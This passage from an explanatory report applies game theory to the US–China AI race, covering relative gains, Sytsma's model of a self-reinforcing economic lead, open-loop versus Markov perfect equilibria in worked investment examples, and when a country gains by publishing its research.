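In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Duncan Snidal defended a different result, that relative gains matter less as the number of countries grows. Models with only the United States and China may therefore overstate the importance of relative gains, because relative gains matter most with two players and these models leave out other countries that might weaken the rivalry.

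The 2024 essay presents a more radical view, from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that all gains are relative when countries bargain over something they might fight for. If two countries divide a territory, one can only get more if the other gets less. The same is true of position in AI, since one country's lead is the other's lag, but published research can make both countries more capable at once. This is a good reason to keep k₁ and the position term separate in the payoff.

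According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists think only that relative gains matter more against a powerful and antagonistic rival. For the US and China, then, the disagreement is mostly about how large θ is and which uses of AI it applies to.

### Is there a finish line?

The economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that the race between the US and China has no finish line and that "there's no such thing as winning". He compared frontier models to cars that go from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour, a difference that matters to racing drivers, though most people would be content with 100. He expects the very best model to matter to a shrinking group of users, while everyone else gets by with something much weaker.

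Furman made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work. The location of the frontier also affects which country's shareholders get rich. But he doubted that AI companies would dominate their markets as Google and Meta did. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas someone can use Claude while a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching has been fairly easy so far.

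Furman's view implies a θ close to zero for most of the economy and a large loss from lagging in security. The security advantage resembles a prize that the countries compete for every year, because today's leader can lose it next year. That keeps the laggard trying, unlike a prize that one country wins for good. His car analogy also suggests that the first term of the payoff should flatten out, because a country with enough capability for ordinary uses gains little from more.

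How much falling behind harms a country's security depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. According to the blog Noahpinion, cyberwarfare will matter less if AI finds and repairs software flaws before attackers can use them, but the balance of power could shift decisively if the country with the best models can break into any system that a weaker model defends. Powell's argument applies directly, because a change in technology would change θ.

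Others think that the race has a finish line, or that governments believe it does. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will win a threshold prize, an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict. If that reduced the harm to whoever came second, it would lower L, and both countries would have less reason to race. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues instead that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a decisive advantage. Anthropic argues that a large American lead by 2028 would be enormously advantageous and that the chance to lock it in may not last. Anthropic sells American models and so has an interest in that conclusion, but how much a country loses by lagging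 does depend most on whether the lead lasts.

The US and China may be competing for different things. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers and companies put more weight on efficient models and wide adoption than on reaching AGI first. A game model that uses a single gap between the countries can't represent the possibility that each is ahead in the race it cares about more.

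### When a lead feeds on itself

How much a country loses by falling behind depends on how long the gap lasts. If the gap grows at a rate λ a year, the discount rate is r, and the position term is linear, a unit of lead today is worth θ/(r − λ) in total. With r = 10%, that is about 3.3θ if the gap shrinks by 20% a year (λ = −0.2), and 20θ if it grows by 5% a year. If it grows by 10% or more, the total has no limit. So the feedback between a lead and later growth can matter more than θ itself.

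Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, examines that feedback in detail. Sytsma models two economies with AGI that can replace human workers completely, and asks when an early lead keeps growing after the advantages that produced it have faded. He calls this a decisive economic advantage. The model follows three gaps between the leader and the follower: technology (X), which is how good their AI is; deployment (Z), which is how widely they use it; and hardware (H). Each is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are:

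dX/dt = φ + λ₁X + β × min(Z, H)

dZ/dt = ξ + ρX + λ₂Z − τ × max(0, Z − H)

dH/dt = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start. The three λs are the rates at which the gaps would grow or shrink on their own, and a negative λ works like δ + a in the equation for the capability gap. With λ₁ = −0.14, for example, a technology gap would halve in about five years. The other terms link the gaps. Wider use improves the leader's technology (β), better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and a larger income gap, Y, pays for more hardware (μ). If deployment runs ahead of hardware, τ holds it back.

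Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to how quickly investment responds to higher productivity and whether a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI.

| | Enough hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast investment** | The lead grows if λ₁ + λ₂ > 0 or βρ > λ₁λ₂ | The lead grows if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ > 0 or βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| **Slow investment** | Same conditions, but the income gap widens more slowly | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can reinforce each other, with no simple condition |

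With enough hardware, a lead can grow even if knowledge spreads to the follower. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, so that λ₁λ₂ = 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead shrinks. If both are 0.25, their product is 0.0625 and the lead eventually grows by about 5% a year. Scarce hardware slows the leader but can protect its lead if its higher income lets it build hardware faster than the follower. With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, that happens if β is above 0.6. An economy can move from one case to another as its hardware runs short or catches up.

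Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo method, running the model 4,000 times with random values. The runs simulated 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and with both fast and slow investment. Every value in a parameter's range was equally likely, and most of the ranges were wide. β and ρ could each be anything from 0 to 1, and λ₁ anything from −0.30 to 0.50.

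The lead eventually shrank in about 21% of the runs and grew in the other 79%. In 51% of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Sytsma chose 100 as a marker of extreme dominance, but a threshold of 50 would have raised the share by only about one percentage point. At 100 times, a leader that put 10% of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income each year. The diverging runs varied widely, though. In those where the lead grew without reaching 100 times, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

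The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the lead grew. The lead shrank in 20% to 24% of runs in every group. But a longer head start made runs more likely to reach the 100-fold gap. With fast investment, 46% of runs reached it after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. With slow investment, the figures were 39% and 58%.

The 79% depends heavily on the range for λ₁. A positive λ₁ represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research, and in this model it is enough by itself to widen the technology gap. About five-eighths of the range is positive, so about 62% of runs should diverge whatever the other parameters are. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. Another 80 got there mainly because income paid for hardware, and 2 because of the loop between technology and deployment. When λ₁ is negative,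 only about one run in 18 reaches a 100-fold gap.

The top of the range, 0.50, comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve technology in the broad sense he models, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up after the follower had copied what it could. The last assumption is the weakest because it depends on absorptive capacity and leakage, which determine how fast a follower catches up.

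Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its technology and hardware growth. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented the 100-fold gap.

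| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most when there was an intelligence explosion. In those runs, strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap about 25% of the time if the follower acted early, compared with 11.5% if it waited for a five-fold gap. Without an explosion, strong denial worked almost as well later as earlier, although weaker versions lost some of their effect. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. The figures for runs without an explosion come from only about 80 cases. The poor results in runs with an explosion are partly due to how he defined the policies, because even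 strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, and λ₁ can be as high as 0.50.

The leader and follower in this model follow fixed rules instead of choosing strategies. Each invests a set share of its income whether it is winning or losing, and the follower changes course only when Sytsma imposes a policy on it. A country with the quadratic payoff would invest more as it fell further behind, which would have the same effect as a lower λ₁ and could turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. With a single threshold prize, the follower might give up, letting the leader pull away faster. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a lead that grows without limit in his model could settle at a very large but finite size.

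## What is the difference between open-loop and Markov perfect equilibrium?

Unlike the economies in Sytsma's model, countries in a game take into account what their rival will do when they choose their investment. The modeller therefore has to decide how much the countries can observe and how firmly they can commit. Open-loop and Markov perfect equilibria rest on different assumptions about this, and the same payoffs can lead to quite different amounts of investment under each.

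### The definitions

*Stochastic differential games for which the open-loop equilibrium is subgame perfect* (Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero, 2018) defines an open-loop strategy as a function of time alone. Here, the strategy is an amount of investment for every date, for example 1.2 a year for five years and 1.1 a year after that. In an open-loop equilibrium, no country can gain by switching to another investment path while its rival's path stays the same.

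A Markov strategy is a rule that gives an amount of investment for every date and every value of the state variables, such as "invest 1 a year, plus 0.05 for each unit we are behind." In a Markov perfect equilibrium, no country can gain by switching to another rule at any date or from any position, including positions that the countries would never reach if both kept to their rules. An open-loop strategy is a Markov strategy that ignores the state variables.

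Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, give a more general definition. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after any history of play. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the part of history that still affects payoffs. Maskin and Tirole identify that part by sorting histories into groups. Two histories belong in the same group if every player would rank its future options the same way after either one, provided that the other players also treat the two alike. The coarsest such grouping gives the state variables.

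If each country's loss depends only on its investment and the gap in capability, the gap is the only state variable needed. Country 1 may be 2 ahead because its lead has shrunk from 10, or because it has come from 6 behind. Both histories leave it with the same choices and the same prospects, so they count as the same state. Capabilities of 100 and 98 also count as the same state as capabilities of 50 and 48. The gap is still sufficient if each country also values its own capability at 1 a year per unit, because the extra 50 units add the same amount to its payoff whatever it does next.

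Maskin and Tirole give several reasons for restricting attention to Markov strategies. These are the simplest strategies consistent with rationality, and no player reacts to something irrelevant merely because the other player does. Minor causes have only minor effects, and past events don't affect behaviour once they stop affecting payoffs. The restriction also rules out strategies that punish a rival for past behaviour, which matter when countries try to keep an agreement.

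### What each country can see and promise

A country plays an open-loop strategy if it cannot see its rival's capability or has committed not to react to it, and a Markov strategy if it sees the gap in capability and cannot make that commitment.

Players can do better by committing to their moves in advance. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) illustrates this with a two-round game in which the players' first moves decide which of three cost tables they face next. If both fix their moves for the two rounds in advance, as in an open-loop equilibrium, their total costs are 3 and 2. If they instead choose their second moves after seeing the result of the first round, their costs are 4 each. When player 2 can react, player 1 has a reason to change its first move, because the change leads to a second round that costs it nothing. Player 2 then changes its first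 move as well, and both end up worse off. De Zeeuw explains that the players don't simply commit because players who can see the position will reconsider, and each should expect the other to do so. But watching and reconsidering can be costly, so he thinks that open-loop equilibria remain relevant.

Washington and Beijing both watch model releases and can respond by changing export controls, subsidies and publication rules, which fits the Markov assumption better. Some investment is harder to change. A government that has paid for half a data centre will probably finish it even if the gap changes. Much of a country's spending over a year or two may therefore follow a path already fixed, but over ten years the country can react to almost everything.

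### The open-loop equilibrium of a small game

The following game is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Neither country publishes anything, so the gap follows

dg/dt = u₁ − u₂ − δg

Each country wants to lead by m and has the quadratic position term from the previous section. Country 1's yearly loss is (q/2)(m − g)² + (c/2)u₁², and country 2's is (q/2)(m + g)² + (c/2)u₂². The parameters are r = 0.05, δ = 0.2, c = 1, q = 0.03 and m = 10. These losses leave out the direct value of capability, so the countries invest only because of their rivalry.

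In the open-loop game, country 1 takes its rival's path as given. The maximum principle, a method that Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed, turns the choice of a whole path into a separate choice at each moment by putting a price on the lead. Let λ₁ be what one more unit of lead is worth to country 1 now, counting all its later benefits. The best path satisfies two conditions:

c·u₁ = λ₁

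dλ₁/dt = (r + δ)λ₁ − q(m − g)

Under the first condition, country 1 invests until the cost of another unit equals its value. The second condition values a unit of lead like an asset, so that its earnings this year, q(m − g), plus any rise in its value exactly offset discounting and obsolescence.

If the countries are level and stay level, the price does not change. Setting dλ₁/dt to zero gives

u₁ = qm/(c(r + δ)) = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2

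and country 2 invests the same. If country 1 starts 2 ahead, the full solution has it investing 1.09 at first and country 2 investing 1.31. Both then move towards 1.2 as the gap closes.

Such plans remain sensible as long as nothing unexpected happens. Suppose that after five years of parity, a discovery puts country 1 ahead by 2. If both countries kept to their plans, each would keep investing 1.2, and the lead would take about 3.5 years to halve. But country 2 would now do better to invest more. Because its original plan is not optimal from this new position, the equilibrium is not perfect.

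### The Markov perfect equilibrium of the same game

To find a Markov perfect equilibrium, a modeller works with a value function, V(g), which is the best total payoff that country 1 can get from a gap of g onwards. It has to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

rV(g) = max over u₁ of { −(q/2)(m − g)² − (c/2)u₁² + V′(g) × [u₁ − u₂(g) − δg] }

The left-hand side is the yearly return on the value of country 1's position, and the right-hand side is this year's payoff plus the change in value as the gap moves. Country 2's investment is now u₂(g), a reaction to the gap, rather than the fixed path it was in the open-loop problem.

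The best choice is u₁ = V′(g)/c. Since losses are quadratic and the gap equation is linear, a natural guess is that V is quadratic too:

V(g) = W + Bg − (A/2)g²

Country 1 then invests (B − Ag)/c and, by symmetry, country 2 invests (B + Ag)/c. Putting these into the equation and matching the terms in g² and in g gives

3A²/c + (r + 2δ)A − q = 0

B = qm/(r + δ + A/c)

With the numbers above, the first equation is 3A² + 0.45A − 0.03 = 0, and its positive root is A = (−0.45 + 0.75)/6 = 0.05. The other root, −0.2, does not give an equilibrium because any gap would grow by 20% a year and the losses would grow with it. The second equation gives B = 0.3/0.30 = 1.0. Each country therefore invests 1.0 when they are level, while at a gap of 2 the laggard invests 1.1 and the leader 0.9.

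| | Open-loop | Markov perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's investment when level | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Laggard's investment, starting from a gap of 2 | 1.31 | 1.1 |
| Leader's investment, starting from a gap of 2 | 1.09 | 0.9 |
| Capability at which each country settles | 6 | 5 |
| Each country's yearly loss when level | 2.22 | 2.0 |

The countries invest less in the Markov perfect equilibrium because a lead causes the rival to invest more. For each unit that country 1 gains, country 2 invests an extra 0.05 a year. The gain therefore shrinks at 25% a year instead of the 20% due to obsolescence alone, which lowers the unit's value to country 1 from 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 to 0.3/0.30 = 1.0. Country 1 also invests a little less once it is ahead, but this does not lower the unit's value, because the savings on investment offset the loss of lead.

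Expecting the rival to react therefore acts like greater impatience. In this example, the Markov perfect path is the same at every gap as the open-loop path with a discount rate of 10% instead of 5%. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* presents a general result of this kind, in which adding a suitable constant to the discount rate turns one equilibrium into the other.

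The example has the same form as the arms race that van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1987) solved in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation*. A Western market economy and an Eastern planned economy build weapons, and each cares about the difference between the two stocks. In the journal version, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (1990) conclude that countries that can monitor each other hold fewer arms and are better off than in the open-loop equilibrium. Both countries would do better still by not investing, which in the example would cut the yearly loss to 1.5. That conclusion suits weapons better than AI, because AI capability has uses besides rivalry.

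Their model also gives a foundation for the equations that Lewis Fry Richardson used to describe arms races. Richardson assumed that a country arms faster the more weapons its rival has, more slowly the more it has itself, and at some constant rate out of grievance. The Markov perfect rule in the example has the same three parts, but they follow from what each country wants and can afford. The response to the rival's stock is 0.05, the drag from the country's own stock is 0.25, and the constant is 1.0.

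### When a lead makes the rival hold back

Other games give the opposite ranking. Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, studied two firms that build production capacity. Because a firm invests less when its rival has more capacity, each builds early to deter the other's investment, and both end up with more capacity than if they had committed to their investment paths in advance.

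A small change to the worked example produces Reynolds's result. Suppose country 1's position is worth 0.3g + 0.0075g² a year, and country 2's is worth −0.3g + 0.0075g². When the countries are level, one more unit of lead is worth 0.3 a year, as before. But each further unit is now worth more than the last to a country that is ahead, and each further unit of lag hurts less. This could describe a market in which the leader takes most of the profits and a distant follower has little left to lose. (It makes sense only for gaps below 20, beyond which falling further behind would appear to help.)

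The same steps now give 3A² − 0.45A + 0.015 = 0, where A is how much less the rival invests for each unit of lead. One solution is A = 0.05. A lead then shrinks at only 15% a year, because the rival invests less when it is behind, and each country invests 0.3/0.20 = 1.5 when they are level. The next table compares this case with the original one and with the linear position term.

| Yearly value of one more unit of lead | Rival's response to it | Open-loop investment when level | Markov perfect investment when level |
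|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 − 0.03g | Invests 0.05 more | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 at every gap | None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 + 0.015g | Invests 0.05 less | 1.2 | 1.5 |

*A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods* (Hattori and Tanaka, 2019) models firms that do research to cut production costs, then compete in output or in prices. If a firm's best reply to a rival's extra output is to produce less, and there are no spillovers, firms that can react to each other do more research at any given level of costs than firms that commit in advance. They do less if the best reply is to produce more.

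De Zeeuw describes another example, in which several countries emit into one atmosphere and each suffers from the total pollution. When countries can see the stock of pollution, each emits more than in the open-loop equilibrium, because it expects the others to respond to the extra pollution by cutting their own emissions.

Whether a lead in AI provokes or discourages the rival depends partly on the shape of the position term. A government whose fear of lagging grows as it falls further behind will respond to a rival's lead by spending more, while a company that sees little profit in third place may spend less. The United States and China could therefore respond to a lead in opposite directions if governments drive investment in one country and investors drive it in the other. An open-loop model would miss this difference.

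### When the two equilibria coincide

In the middle row of the table, each country invests the same amount in both equilibria. If each unit of lead is worth θ a year at every gap, its total value is θ/(r + δ) however far ahead or behind a country is. Each country therefore invests θ/(c(r + δ)) regardless of the gap, so neither can influence its rival's investment by changing the gap. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw point out the same result for their arms race model when defence is linear in the lead.

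*An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games* (Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a larger class of games, using a climate model of a global north and a global south as its example. The payoffs and growth equations must be linear in the state variables, and the state variables and the players' choices must appear in separate terms, but investment costs can take many forms. The open-loop equilibria in the paper are also Markov perfect. A model in which more capable AI makes each unit of research spending more productive would break the separation condition, because it multiplies investment by capability.

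Some races for a single prize have the same property. In an example that Josa-Fombellida and Rincón-Zapatero take from Chaim Fershtman, the state variable is the probability that some event, such as a breakthrough, has already happened. The players' efforts change the chance of the event, but past efforts do not make current ones more effective. Every payoff the players can still influence is multiplied by the probability that the event has not yet happened. This scales the stakes without changing which action is best, so the open-loop equilibrium is subgame perfect. A model of two countries racing to AGI could have this structure only if the chance of reaching it next year depended on next year's effort and not on accumulated capability.

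*Quantitative Comparison of Closed- and Open-Loop Linear-Quadratic N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2026) is the most recent comparison of the two equilibria. In its games, each player's effort drives only that player's own state variable, and players affect each other only through their losses. If no player's loss contains a product of different players' state variables, the two equilibria are identical. If the losses contain such products with a small weight ε, the mean squared difference between the equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε², where N is the number of players. When ε shrinks like 1/N², this difference goes to zero as the number of players grows.

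The theorem is of little help with only two players. The worked example contains the kind of product that can make the two equilibria differ, because expanding (m − k₁ + k₂)² gives a k₁k₂ term whose coefficient is twice the size of those on k₁² and k₂². The size of the difference therefore has to be calculated from the solution. When the countries are level, open-loop investment exceeds Markov perfect investment by (A/c)/(r + δ) = 0.05/0.25, or 20%. With a rivalry weight ten times as large, the difference would be 100%.

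The difference matters less when capability also has direct value. If each unit of capability also yielded 1 a year to the country that has it, each country would invest 4 more in both equilibria. The totals would be 5.2 and 5.0, a difference of 4%. The choice between the two equilibria therefore matters most when rivalry is the main reason to invest.

### More than one Markov perfect equilibrium

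The quadratic value function was a guess that worked, but other functions may work too, because the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation is a differential equation with no boundary condition to select one solution. De Zeeuw reports that Tsutsui and Mino (1990) studied a game between two firms whose market price adjusts slowly and found equilibria with nonlinear strategies besides the usual linear one. Some of these came close to the outcome the firms would have chosen jointly.

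The worked example shows where the freedom comes from. If ρ is how much a country adds to its investment for each unit that its rival pulls ahead, then any smooth symmetric equilibrium has to satisfy, when the countries are level,

investment = 0.3/(0.25 + ρ)

The linear solution is ρ = 0.05, with investment of 1.0. If each country expected a sharper response of 0.125, each would invest 0.8. But this condition applies only at parity, and a Markov perfect equilibrium also requires that the countries would want to respond as expected at every other gap. Even linear strategies need not be unique, since A = 0.1 also solves the equation in the variant where leads discourage the rival. Each country then invests 2.0 at parity, and a gap neither grows nor shrinks.

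Many of the nonlinear solutions that economists found after 1990 exist only for a limited range of the state variable. Such a strategy is hard to call an equilibrium because it doesn't specify what a player does outside that range. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, solve this by letting strategies jump. But a jump can leave the equation for the state variable without an ordinary solution, so the payoffs can't be computed. Textbooks such as *Differential Games in Economics and Management Science*, by Dockner, Jorgensen and colleagues, discussed this second problem without solving it. Jaakkola and Wagener use a broader notion of solution, which gives payoffs for every combination of strategies, and find all the symmetric equilibria of a climate game.

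Most earlier work relied on the linear equilibrium, which is one of the worst, since players do at least as well in any equilibrium whose value function has no jumps. In a calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes between 50% and 100% of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation. It is sustained by a threat that depends only on the amount of carbon in the air. Countries keep the stock low because, if it rose slightly, they would all emit more and it would drift up to a much worse level. Other equilibria involve severe coordination failures, in which every country pollutes heavily because none could reverse the buildup alone.

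These welfare results do not transfer directly to the gap between the US and China, because all countries in the climate game want less carbon, whereas the two countries here pull the gap in opposite directions. The theory also covers only one state variable, so it does not apply to a model with two capabilities and an open knowledge pool. But it is still a good reason to treat 1.0 as the investment in one equilibrium of the example, not as the only prediction for countries that watch each other.

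### Solving backwards on a computer

With most payoff functions, the game cannot be solved by hand. A modeller can instead divide time into periods and work backwards from the last one, which is called backward induction. The worked example applies this method to countries that invest once a year. Each year the gap goes from g to 0.8g + u₁ − u₂, and the year's loss depends on the gap after investment.

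In the last year, a unit of lead matters only that year, so each country invests 0.3 when they are level. With two years left, a unit of lead also helps in the final year. Obsolescence leaves 0.8 of it, and the rival's response in the final year takes away 0.02. The rest is worth about 0.22 after discounting, so each country invests 0.52. With three years left it invests 0.68, with five years 0.87 and with ten years 1.03. Far from the end, investment settles at 1.07, compared with 1.26 in the open-loop version of the yearly game. Both are slightly above the continuous-time figures because the game is played in yearly steps.

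*The Power Game* (2026) applies the method to two AI laboratories with almost the same gap equation. Part of the prize goes to whichever laboratory solves a problem first, and the probability of being first rises smoothly with the lead. The rest comes from selling services repeatedly. In that market, price competition gives the leader a profit equal to its quality advantage and the laggard nothing, so the prize has a kink where the laboratories are level. If each part makes up half of the prize, a unit of lead gained from parity is worth five times as much as a unit of lag avoided. The value function may then have no well-defined slope at parity, where the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman method needs one.

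The calculation allows 41 possible gaps, 7 levels of training for each laboratory and 3 periods. For each gap in the last period, the program fills in a 7 × 7 table of payoffs and finds a Nash equilibrium. It then adds the discounted equilibrium values to the payoffs of the period before. The whole game takes 123 tables. Some tables may have several equilibria, so the modeller has to choose a rule for selecting one, and a different rule can change the results in every earlier period. If the smallest amount of training on the grid is too large, the program can produce an equilibrium in which neither laboratory trains, although each would gain from training a little.

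An open-loop equilibrium needs a different calculation. Chen and Shi (2022), in *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies*, compute one for a climate model with 12 regions, including the US and China. Each region finds its best path for the whole period, given the paths that the others chose in the previous round, and the program repeats this until the paths stop changing. They also simulate regions that make a plan, carry out its first step, then plan again from the new position, each time assuming that the others will continue as they are. That may be closer to how governments behave than either equilibrium, since regions can respond to surprises without a full theory of how their rivals will react.

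### Can a country see the gap?

Maskin and Tirole assume that everyone knows the whole history of play. In AI, each government sees its rival's released models, papers and some of its construction, but a laboratory can use a better model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The gap between the best public models may therefore differ a good deal from the actual gap, which is the one in the equations. This is a serious objection to a Markov perfect model, because a country cannot react to a gap it does not see.

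According to van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, the open-loop equilibrium results when countries can monitor their own stocks but not each other's. In the example, this secrecy raises each country's investment from 1.0 to 1.2 and its yearly loss from 2.0 to 2.22. They recommend that treaties let countries observe each other's weapons, but whether this helps depends on whether a country's lead makes its rival invest more or less. In the variant where a lead discourages the rival, seeing the gap raises investment from 1.2 to 1.5, because each country invests more to discourage the other.

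If only part of a lead is visible, the rival responds less to it, and investment falls between the open-loop and Markov perfect levels. With a response of 0.025 per unit instead of 0.05, each country would invest 0.3/0.275, or about 1.09. Each country would also have a reason to invest where the other cannot see it, because a hidden unit of lead keeps its value longer.

Even open-loop equilibrium assumes that each country knows where both started and can work out what the other will do, so neither is wrong about the gap. Real governments can misjudge the gap, which affects what they spend. If two countries were level but each believed it was 4 behind, each would invest 1.2 under the Markov perfect rule, and monitoring would have achieved nothing. *Finite State Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Fershtman and Pakes) extends Markov perfect equilibrium to players who each see only some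 of the relevant variables. Each player acts on what it observes, and its strategy is optimal given its beliefs about how those variables will change. A model of hidden laboratories would need something like this, with Washington and Beijing each making its own estimate of the gap.

A country may also be unsure what its rival wants. Maskin and Tirole quote an objection from the economist Ariel Rubinstein: if a bargainer's strategy is always to ask for half, and it asks for 60% seventeen times in a row, the other side must still believe that it will ask for half next time. Likewise, under a Markov strategy in an AI race, Washington would ignore years of unexpectedly high Chinese spending, except for its effect on the gap. Maskin and Tirole reply that this is really a game in which players do not know each other's preferences, so the right concept is an equilibrium in which each player updates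 its beliefs as it watches the other act. Each country's estimate of its rival's rivalry weight would then become a state variable alongside the gap, and a country might hold back its spending to seem less hostile than it is.

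## When does it pay a country to publish what it learns?

A country that publishes its research helps its rival, but it can still benefit overall because publishing may bring it users, outside improvements, influence over technical standards, and researchers who want to work there. The small game below compares these benefits with the advantage the rival gains. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

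### The condition for publishing

Each country learns from what the other is publishing now, as in the flow form. For country 1:

dk₁/dt = u₁ + a₁s₂u₂ − δk₁

yearly payoff = bk₁ + θ(k₁ − k₂) + βs₁u₁ − (c/2)u₁²

Here b is the yearly value of a unit of capability regardless of the rival's capability, and β is the direct benefit of publishing one unit of research. Country 2 has the same equations with 1 and 2 swapped.

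One more unit of capability gives country 1 b + θ a year for as long as it lasts, which is worth (b + θ)/(r + δ) in total. One more unit in country 2's hands costs country 1 θ/(r + δ). If country 1 builds a unit and publishes a share s₁ of it, country 2 turns a₂s₁ of that into capability of its own. To country 1, building the unit is therefore worth

(b + θ)/(r + δ) − a₂s₁θ/(r + δ) + βs₁

Publishing a larger share raises this total only if

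β > a₂θ/(r + δ)

A country publishes everything if β is above this threshold and nothing if β is below it. The value of capability in direct use, b, does not affect the threshold, because a country can still use what it has published.

Country 1 invests until the cost of one more unit, cu₁, equals what the unit is worth. With β = 0, that gives

u₁ = [b + θ(1 − a₂s₁)]/(c(r + δ))

A positive β adds βs₁/c to investment. When β is small, publishing lowers investment because part of each new unit strengthens the rival. Neither country's best choice depends on the gap, so the open-loop equilibrium is also Markov perfect.

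### Why both countries keep their research closed

Suppose b = θ = 1, c = 4, r = 0.05, δ = 0.2 and both countries have an absorptive capacity of 0.5. Each unit of a country's own capability is worth 8 to it, each unit of its rival's capability lowers its payoff by 4, and the threshold for β is 2. If β = 0, a country that publishes nothing invests 2 a year, and one that publishes everything invests 1.5.

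Both countries start from zero capability. The table gives each country's average discounted payoff, which is r times the discounted total, so a steady payoff of 1 a year counts as 1. Country 1's payoff comes first.

| | Country 2 publishes | Country 2 stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 publishes** | 4.5, 4.5 | −3.5, 8 |
| **Country 1 stays closed** | 8, −3.5 | 0, 0 |

With constant investment, a country's average capability on this measure is 1/(r + δ) times what it adds each year (four times, here). If both countries publish, each adds 1.5 a year from its own research and 0.75 from its rival's. Each averages 9, neither leads, and each spends 4.5 on research, so each gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If both stay closed, each adds 2 a year and averages 8 but spends 8 on research, so each gets 0. If only country 2 publishes, country 1 averages 11 and country 2 averages 6, so country 1 leads by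 5. Country 1 gets 11 + 5 − 8 = 8, and country 2 gets 6 − 5 − 4.5 = −3.5.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by staying closed whether its rival publishes (8 against 4.5) or stays closed (0 against −3.5). Both therefore stay closed and get 0, although each would get 4.5 if both published. Publishing lowers a country's own payoff by 3.5 and raises its rival's by 8, whatever the rival does. A closed rival's research lowers a country's payoff by 8 through lost position. If the rival publishes, that loss falls to 6, and what the country learns from the research fully offsets it.

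The dilemma disappears if β is large enough. With β = 3, a country that publishes invests 2.25 a year, and each country gets about 10.1 if both publish. If only one closed its research, it would get 8, so neither has a reason to close. With β = 1, each would get about 6.1 if both published, but a country that closed alone would still get 8. An agreement to publish would also solve the problem if the countries could enforce it.

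The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that each unit published brings the same benefit. The benefit per unit probably falls as a country publishes more, because a few good releases may be enough to attract users and recruits. Suppose the first results a country publishes bring 3 per unit, the last ones 1, and the benefit falls evenly in between. With a threshold of 2, the country publishes half of its research.

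### Where the benefit could come from

Most of β is hard to measure, but outside contributions fit easily into the game. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) lists bug fixes, model improvements and technical extensions as benefits to the developer, along with a better reputation that helps it recruit. There is some evidence that outsiders improve what developers release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares open models with versions that other people have built from them, and finds that the best of these versions repeatedly match or beat the official release in every size class.

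Suppose that for every unit a country publishes, outsiders add e units to its capability. They publish their improvements too, so the rival absorbs half of them. With the numbers above, the additions are worth 8e to the country, but it loses 2e because its position relative to the rival weakens. If there is no other benefit, publishing is worthwhile when the net gain of 6e exceeds the 2 lost by publishing the original unit, so outsiders have to give back more than a third of what the country publishes. This condition is hard to meet for research that cost billions of dollars, but easier for a model that many companies adapt to their own work, if the developer can learn from what they do.

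### Why the country behind risks less

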